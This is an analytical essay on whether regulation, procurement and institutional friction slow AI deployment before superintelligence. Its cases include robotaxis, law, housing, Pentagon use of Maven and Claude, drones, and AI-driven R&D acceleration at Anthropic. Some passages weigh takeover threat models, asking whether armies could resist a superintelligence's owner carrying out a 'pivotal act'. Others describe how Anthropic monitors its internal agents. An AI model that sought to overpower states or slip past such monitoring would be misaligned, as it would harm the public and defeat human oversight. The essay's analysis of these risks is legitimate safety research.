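In China the national government can stop the expansion of driverless taxis in every city at once. Baidu's Apollo Go began running them in Wuhan in 2022. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 stopped in the street, stranding passengers, and the company suspended its service in the city. Regulators then stopped issuing new licences, which prevented every company from adding cars, starting tests or entering new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They had also stopped issuing licences for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that the taxis would put drivers out of work.

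Both freezes were temporary. By July 2026 China was issuing permits again (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and the company Momenta had received a licence to test in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*). In August, Apollo Go returned to the outskirts of Wuhan, where traffic is lighter. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that customers in one district could get a ride, while those in another waited a long time without finding a car. Baidu had still not publicly explained what went wrong, but it was already operating in 28 cities worldwide.

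Waymo's cars had a less dramatic failure during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It led to no comparable national freeze, and Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) noted that driverless services were due to start in six more American cities and London that year. A company in the United States has to seek permission repeatedly, but a single accident is less likely than in China to stop it from operating nationwide.

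### Legal practice

GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023, but an AI can't get a licence to practise law. American states generally forbid anyone without a licence to represent other people in court or give them legal advice. A LessWrong commenter argues that the main bottleneck in law is lawyers' power to exclude competitors, rather than a shortage of time or knowledge.

Such a rule protects lawyers' incomes more than it limits how much legal work gets done. A law firm may use as much AI as it likes if a lawyer takes responsibility for the result. Suppose a contract takes ten hours to draft and one hour to check. If AI does the drafting, the same lawyer can finish eleven contracts in the time one used to take. The hour of checking still limits output, and the lawyer can't safely skip it while AI still invents cases and the client can sue over mistakes.

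In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. Because human solicitors remain accountable for what the firm's system produces, the regulator could let an AI-based firm compete in part of the legal market without deciding who is liable when an AI makes a mistake on its own.

More legal work may not mean more output, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of longer court filings. AI also makes it easier to demand money over dubious patents. The LessWrong commenter thinks the law currently favours people who want to stop something over those who want to build it. If so, cheap legal work could add to the delays in energy and housing that Dourado complains about.

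### Construction

Dourado's argument is strongest for housing. In *The Office Theory of Everything*, the property writer Dror Poleg agrees that technology does not significantly constrain housing costs. Better building methods already exist, but they haven't lowered prices because regulation and market structure make them hard to use at scale. Poleg doubts that AI will succeed where existing technology failed. Dourado also doubts that construction robots will change much, because they require so much capital.

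Before issuing a building permit, an official checks the plans against the building code, which AI might do in minutes. But a permit can also require a political decision about whether a block of flats may be built on that street, and neighbours can fight it. Some of Dourado's readers hoped language models would write persuasive letters supporting new housing, but opponents can use the same models to write objections.

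Poleg also cites an argument that housing's failure to innovate holds back productivity in the rest of the economy. That would make land use a bottleneck even for sectors that are open to AI. But Dourado's evidence comes mainly from big cities in rich countries. A government that wanted automated factories could put them where few people live, and might meet much less resistance than a developer does in San Francisco.

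### Rules aimed at AI itself

Many of these rules are older than modern AI, but governments are now also writing rules specifically for AI, and some have already loosened them. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. If superintelligence arrived before those dates, the duties would never have slowed the weaker systems that came first. Even after they take effect, they may not slow every company much. Vara, for example, says its monitoring system already provides the human oversight that the Act will require.

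In September 2026 California banned employers from dismissing workers based only on an AI's decision. The ban keeps a person involved in each dismissal, but the employer can still give the worker's tasks to AI. The ban should have little effect on output unless courts require managers to examine each case closely.

Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Such delays affect the supply of computing, which AI companies need both to serve customers and to develop better models. If the companies cut research in response, superintelligence would come later and society would have more time to adopt existing systems. If they rationed customers instead, deployment would slow while research continued, as the friction reply requires. Unlike housing, a data centre can serve people in another state, so the companies can also build outside Texas.

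### Which barriers last

| Case | Technology worked | Permission | Use in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 2017, on tests | Assistance since 1998 in the US; AI alone for clearly normal mammograms since September 2026 in the EU | About half of US radiologists use AI | Reliability, liability and payment |
| New drugs | By 2023, for predicting protein shapes | None needed for discovery; trials for each drug | Mainly before trials begin | Time needed for trials |
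| Driverless taxis, US | 2020 | Phoenix 2020, San Francisco 2023, other cities since | About 4,000 Waymo cars in 15 cities | Supply of cars and local permission |
| Driverless taxis, China | 2022 | Since 2022, with freezes in 2024–25 and 2026 | Apollo Go in 28 cities worldwide | Central government approval |
| Law | 2023, on a bar exam | An AI-based firm in England since 2025 | A tool under lawyers' supervision | Licences and liability |
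| Housing | Better methods predate modern AI | Site by site | Little effect on prices | Land-use decisions |

Only land use looks like a lasting barrier to output. Licensing may permanently stop AI from replacing lawyers, but it doesn't stop lawyers from using AI to do more work. In radiology and driving, the law has delayed AI by some years. CheXNet beat radiologists on a test nine years before Vara received its certificate, and Waymo's share of the taxi business is still tiny six years after it opened in Phoenix. Both periods are longer than Davidson's median takeoff of about three years, but they overstate the friction because engineers spent much of that time making the technology reliable.

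Some places allow AI to work unsupervised years, but not decades, before others. San Francisco allowed paid driverless rides three years after Phoenix had them, and Europe now lets AI clear mammograms alone, while American insurers still commonly refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. Places that go first give hesitant regulators elsewhere evidence, but a driverless taxi service in Phoenix is still no use to someone who needs a ride in Boston.

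The cases also give some reason to doubt that rapid growth would end such rules. Europe let AI read mammograms alone during a shortage of radiologists, when few people stood to lose their jobs. China froze taxi permits when drivers feared losing their jobs, and California's ban also protects people at risk of dismissal. If AI made the economy grow by 20 or 30 percent a year, loosening the rules would bring much larger gains, but many more people would probably also have a reason to defend them.

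## Case reports from armed forces

Few of these rules apply to armies, so they could adopt AI much faster. If armed forces adopt intermediate AI quickly, whoever builds the first superintelligence will face much stronger opponents than today's, even if the civilian economy has barely changed. If they adopt it slowly, the balance of power may stay roughly as it is until superintelligence arrives, as the friction reply requires.

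### Why some military innovations spread slowly

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains the speed of military change with his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that to adopt an innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. An innovation spreads slowly if each unit costs a lot or if an army has to reorganise to use it well. The table shows three of the book's cases, as summarised in Albert Chavez's review.

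| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most countries bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers instead of building their own |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The gap between the major powers and other states widened |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA and ETA did not |

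Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but lost its lead to navies that reorganised around carriers. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, so it used carriers to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed.

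*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI. Software that searches drone video for targets should be easy to adopt, because it threatens nobody's status and leaves the rest of the force as it was. Replacing a few expensive piloted aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be much harder. Horowitz's example is the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. The US military declined to fund it, which he attributes to bureaucratic resistance.

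He also distinguishes two ways AI could affect the balance of power. If military AI is mostly adapted civilian technology, many countries will get it at about the same time, and being first will bring little advantage. If it depends on secret military research, or on more computing than most countries can afford, the leaders could stay ahead.

The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of an organisation's ability to change. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that group size would be a better guide. But the theory predicts fairly clearly that armies will adopt AI much faster in their offices than in their weapons.

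### AI at headquarters

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million people on the platform by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). At the end of August the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026). In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a further rise.

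Two million users is two-thirds of the Pentagon's workforce, about the same as the 62 percent of Americans who used AI by May, so the Pentagon's bureaucracy has not kept its staff from adopting AI as widely as the public. But as in the civilian surveys, someone who asks one question a week counts as a user.

Some tasks have become much faster. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain whose team built an AI agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division says it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The same team cut another reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the builders' own figures for tasks they chose.

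The Maven Smart System is much closer to the fighting. It puts drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports on a single map, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapons could strike them. A person checks the AI's labels and orders the strike. In military exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Its developer, Palantir, claims the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that it had reached roughly 80,000.

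Maven is still spreading. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps' licence covered only certain commands and one secret network. A new agreement then opened the system to every command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines had already used it in one month that summer.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used Maven to pick out priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign it began against Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that American and Israeli forces hit more targets per day in the campaign's opening days than in any of their other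 recent campaigns.

The pace fell after the first day. Terrill counts a little over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, so the next three days together added only about as many as the first day had. Over the 38-day campaign, American forces struck 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

Targeting software no longer limited the number of strikes. An official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) said that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Strikes averaged about 7 percent of that capacity. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains that aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Planners had also probably used up much of their original target list, and people need time to confirm new targets. Similarly,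 programmers at the software company wrote code faster than their colleagues could review it.

Computing capacity was another constraint. Peak daily use of Maven's language models rose about 45-fold during the campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that failing to keep up with demand had replaced the adversary as his biggest fear.

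We know little about how accurate the system was. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how it had performed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the most recent public tests, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. It adds that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were right. A strike on an Iranian school killed more than 150 people, but the evidence so far suggests that outdated intelligence and disconnected databases were to blame, not a specific AI error.

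### Procurement, testing and trust

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "speed wins." GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory rule that slows AI. The strategy also told the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

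In practice the department takes much longer. GenAI.mil launched with only Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok didn't join until 31 August, at least eight months later. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls the step "long-anticipated". The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

Some of the delay comes from security approval. Before software can run on a military network, officials must certify that it is secure, which can take 12 to 18 months. In a survey of department decision-makers in mid-2026, none reported approval times under six months. AI companies update their models every few months, so a version can be out of date before officials approve it. Hospitals have the same problem with retrained models.

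Classified networks are another obstacle, because few models run on them. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to offer its models there, through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. Fifteen months later, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using Claude in a major air campaign. That is quick for an army, probably because Maven already had data connections and thousands of trained users before Claude was added. A better model could use the same connections, so the lag should be shorter for later models, as Christiano expects.

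The board's waivers can't fix a shortage of people. The department has too few machine learning engineers and too few operators trained to notice when a chatbot makes things up, and a new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. Habits also change slowly. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, notes that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

The Pentagon has also reduced its testing capacity. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the department's independent testing office, which has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The division responsible for the ethical use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to The Vanguard's *GAO*, which summarises a report by a congressional watchdog.

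Less testing gets a system to the troops sooner, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they don't trust, so cutting tests can slow adoption in the end. Too much trust is also dangerous. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British jet and an American one over Iraq, killing three aircrew, even though the Patriot was a mature system with decades of testing behind it.

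American policy requires an extra review of autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before use in the field. They can waive this review when the military need is urgent, so the directive would probably delay such weapons least in a major war.

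### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also cause friction by restricting how an army uses their product. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. During contract renegotiations, the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 the government barred military contractors from using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Central Command still used it in the war with Iran, which began the next day.

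In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

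Anthropic's refusal has made extra work for the Pentagon, but doesn't seem to have left it without AI for long. Michael said that connecting another company's model to classified systems takes a lot of work, and that the department would never again depend on a single model. By 1 May the Pentagon had authorised eight AI companies on its most highly classified networks, up from one. Under a presidential memorandum issued in June, it must end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology. A refusal would matter more if one company were far ahead of the others, or if all the leading companies refused together.

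The dispute also counts against any plan for a pivotal act that depends on governments staying as they were. The American government already regards the design of a company's model as a matter of national security, and it has tried to force a leading AI company to give up control over how the military uses its models. If a company built a superintelligence, that government would probably be prepared to intervene.

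### Drones in peacetime and in war

Progress has been much slower with weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones and other craft by August 2025. The exact number delivered is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that it seems to have been in the hundreds. Since "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the programme probably delivered less than half its target on time.

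Its former director, T.S. Allen, gave a more favourable account, saying that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left in summer 2025, with "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, 2025), and that the goal was still within reach. Supporters also argue that Replicator's more important aim was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. But Responsible Statecraft describes technical faults and trouble integrating the systems, which more contracts would not fix.

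Drone Dominance, a later programme for small attack drones, has also had delays. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reported that only three of its suppliers had filled their first orders. Neros, the first to do so, had delivered 2,400 drones by early July 2026. By comparison, Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned craft a year.

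Most of those are small drones that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, so some drones now carry AI that keeps them flying towards a target the pilot has chosen. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells such guidance for $300 per drone. A study that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, although their strikes are still imprecise.

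Cheap AI can therefore greatly increase what an army gets for its money. Suppose a drone costs $500 without AI guidance and $800 with it. If 15 percent of the plain drones reach their targets, the army spends about $3,300 for each one that gets there. If 75 percent of the AI-guided drones reach theirs, it spends about $1,070 for each, so the same budget gets roughly three times as many drones to their targets.

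The war in Ukraine encouraged both sides to adopt this technology quickly, but every unmanned system there still needs at least one person, and many need a crew. In January 2026 The Fourth Law's chief executive said that people overstated the progress of drone swarms. Many units use a simpler solution to avoid jamming, connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable.

Some of the remaining obstacles are limits on capability. A small, disposable drone can't carry a powerful computer, and the best object-detection models that run on portable hardware do about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. More advanced models can judge whether a tank is already wrecked, but they run too slowly on such hardware. Better chips and smaller models could remove these limits even if the army using the drones didn't change.

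### Cyber operations

Cyber operations need little new equipment, so Horowitz's theory suggests that AI should spread quickly through them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The attackers used a commercial product, so they didn't have to wait for a defence ministry to develop or buy a system.

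Attackers also face shorter delays than defenders. An American military unit that wants to defend its network with a new AI tool may have to wait more than a year for security approval, while an intruder needs no such approval. If both sides get a better model on the same day, the attacker can use it first. These uneven delays make the period before superintelligence more dangerous instead of keeping it unchanged.

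An attacker that relies on a commercial model can lose access if the company running it notices the attack and closes the account. Even a large increase in espionage could leave the balance of power unchanged, because an intelligence service still has to work out what the stolen material means and persuade its government to act on it. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare*, an article in Foreign Policy (2026), predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents for offensive cyber operations over the next few years.

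### Whether AI has changed who could win

Armies have clearly adopted AI for staff work, and Ukraine and Russia have put limited forms of it into weapons. There is much less evidence that AI has changed who could win a war.

Steckler concludes that AI made American airstrikes in Iran faster and more numerous but "has neither led to strategic success nor changed the nature of how America fights". He compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the United States dropped hundreds of thousands of bombs and still lost. Defense One (2026) similarly argues that nothing in the targeting system connects the targets it finds with the aims of the war.

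Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea is a better candidate. A small Ukrainian force kept Russia's fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports. But Clark, Patt and Crone say Ukraine won by changing its equipment and tactics faster than Russia could respond, not by having a wonder weapon. Horowitz now thinks the character of war has changed (*The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Council on Foreign Relations). He credits a combination of AI, cheap commercial manufacturing and precision guidance. Precision guidance is about 50 years old, so it is hard to say how much of the change is due to AI.

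The technology may also be spreading too widely to give anyone a lasting advantage. Investigators have found Nvidia's small AI processors in both Russian and Ukrainian drones, though Russia has to get them through grey markets. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons, and that smaller states and armed groups now have a better chance against it. This fits Horowitz's prediction for military AI that comes from civilian companies.

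A pivotal act depends on how strong the major armies are compared with the superintelligence, so the friction reply needs more than an unchanged balance between rivals. If every major army became ten times as effective, none would gain on the others, but all of them would be harder for the superintelligence's owner to overpower. So far they have faster headquarters and somewhat better drones, which seems too little to stop a superintelligence that could design its own weapons.

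The evidence about China is much weaker. Ruzic (2026) draws on Chinese-language doctrine in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* and argues that institutions, not technology, hold the United States back. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Doctrine and training show what Chinese commanders are preparing for, but not how many units use AI or how well it works. If China has adopted AI much faster or more slowly than the United States, the military balance could already be shifting without outsiders being able to measure it.

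### Whether rivalry or war shortens the lag

Rivalry seems to speed up software adoption. The Pentagon justifies its AI strategy as part of a race, and its top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reports. GenAI.mil reached half the workforce in about six months. War may speed up adoption further, since use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89 percent in a month during the Iran campaign. Neither case isolates the effect of competition, because Pentagon leaders were heavily promoting the software at the same time.

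Rivalry has done much less to speed up the deployment of hardware. Replicator's drones were not delivered on time despite fear of China, and Steckler thinks that even a limited war leaves most of the barriers in place. He thinks that a total war against an equal opponent would remove most of them, as threats to a country's survival have done before, but that factories, components and new ways of fighting would still take time.

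A three-year takeoff would therefore be long enough for armies to install AI in most of their headquarters, and perhaps for a country fighting for survival to build large numbers of partly autonomous drones. A country at peace would probably not build that many in the same time. If it waited until a war began, it might also lose its suppliers. American manufacturers, for example, still have no adequate replacement for the Chinese components they would need to mass-produce autonomous drones, and China is the opponent that most worries the Pentagon.

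## Records from inside AI companies

An AI company can put its newest model to work sooner than an army can, because it doesn't have to buy the model, certify it for a classified network or wait for parts. If AI companies speed up AI research while hospitals, builders and ministries carry on as before, AI could improve very quickly in a world that still looks normal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers this possible. Anthropic expects that even if AI becomes able to build its own successors, the pace most people feel "will still be set by the bottlenecks".

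CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, describes two views of AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers expect the research to become fully automated, while others see AI as one more software tool for researchers. Companies have since published figures that make it easier to judge between these views.

### What the companies count

In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic later reported a stricter count, in which Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's production code as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The stricter count also attributes some automatically generated code to people,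 so Claude's true share may be higher.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90 percent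 of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other work records, and its own models did the rating.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person still had to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. So a system can meet OpenAI's definition and still depend heavily on its supervisors.

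AI use inside AI companies has grown much faster than use elsewhere. The ratio of Claude-led work to other work at Anthropic grew about 35-fold in six months, while the ratio of AI users to non-users among American firms grew by less than 30 percent in eight months. The two ratios measure different things, and Anthropic's rose partly because its models improved, but no hospital or ministry has changed its work nearly that fast.

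Anthropic has frictions of its own. Human code review has become a bottleneck there, as it did at the software company that set out to double its output, and employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. But Anthropic can change its own rules, and Claude automatically reviews every proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

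It supervises its agents in a similar way. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks each action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those. A hospital would have to persuade a regulator and an insurer before it could replace its human checks with software in this way.

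### How much faster the models improve

METR, the organisation that ran the two programming trials, has made the only detailed outside assessment of how much this speeds up AI progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

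The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

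METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR's central estimates therefore put AI's effect at a little less than a doubling, though the uncertainty is large enough to include one.

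These estimates have risen quickly during 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key domains. In August, Anthropic estimated in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5.

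METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

Employees report much larger gains. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling of overall speed, because AI doesn't speed up every step. If AI made 55 percent of the work on a new model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged,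 the whole job would go about twice as fast.

Some of the extra output also does little to improve models. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's service. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it without AI. An employee could fairly count those fixes as a huge gain even though they didn't make the next model arrive any sooner.

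Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. The index may overstate the speed-up, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also thinks the index could understate future gains if AI takes over more kinds of research.

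### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace becomes a runaway loop only if each round of progress makes the next one faster. Suppose Anthropic now makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. If every later round also takes six months, AI improves quickly but steadily. If each round instead takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the rounds take 6, 4.8, 3.8 months and so on, and even an unlimited number would fit into 30 months. Real limits would stop the series sooner, but AI could have changed enormously by then. METR's estimate compares the average pace in two periods, so it can't show which of these paths Anthropic is on.

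People still do the parts of research that depend most on judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would matter more soon.

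Anthropic has tried to measure this judgement directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The models could therefore help researchers avoid mistakes but were still far from replacing good researchers.

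OpenAI's data may be less dramatic. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted the company's results on real research tasks as flat. He wrote in September, before METR's report. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic says chip production, electricity and research judgement could still stall the trend, although it thinks this is unlikely.

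### How long the interval might last

The slow-deployment argument depends on how much time passes between intermediate AI and superintelligence. Nobody knows how much progress separates the two, but METR's estimates show how the pace of research affects the time between them. The table gives the remaining progress as the number of years it would take at Anthropic's old pace, and its inputs are illustrative.

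| Progress needed, at the old pace | 1.3 times as fast | Twice as fast | Three times as fast | Twice as fast now, with the pace doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | 1.0 years |
| 6 years | 4.6 years | 3 years | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 12 years | 9.2 years | 6 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |

If the pace of progress keeps doubling, uncertainty about how much progress remains has much less effect on the wait. Quadrupling the remaining amount from 3 to 12 years' worth of progress adds only 1.4 years.

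Another approach is to extrapolate the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. Anthropic says this length has recently doubled about every four months, reaching 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If the trend continued, it would reach 96 hours in early 2027 and 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, in early 2028. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) more cautiously says that AI might match researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". However, METR's existing tasks are too short to measure the newest models well, and a model that fails half the time would still need a lot of supervision.

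The fastest forecasts leave only a year or two before superintelligence. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully improve itself less than a year away, and notes that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will become far better than people at every cognitive task within a year of coding being fully automated. Adding that year to OpenAI's target would put superintelligence in about March 2029, a little over two years from now.

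The slowest forecasts leave decades for AI to be deployed before superintelligence arrives. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive if it arrived this century. The median expert answered 2050, and the median forecaster with a strong record answered 2047. AI qualified only if it outperformed 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, and superintelligence would be more capable still. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

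How much slow deployment matters depends heavily on which of these forecasts is right. Driverless taxis and AI radiology have spread too slowly to change their trades much in a little over two years, but they could change them completely by 2050. Armies could adopt office software even in the time the fast forecast allows, as the Pentagon did with GenAI.mil.

The time available for adoption also depends on when AI first becomes capable of transforming the economy. If today's models could already do so with full use, society has from now until superintelligence to adopt them. If only the automated researchers of 2028 could, the fast forecast leaves a year, and almost any approval process would be too slow. The friction reply is therefore strongest if intermediate AI arrives late and research then accelerates sharply, but this combination also requires a faster loop than METR has measured.

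### Models that customers can't use

AI companies have begun to create a new kind of friction by holding back their own models. Frictions usually slow a model's adoption after its release, but customers can't adopt a model that hasn't been released.

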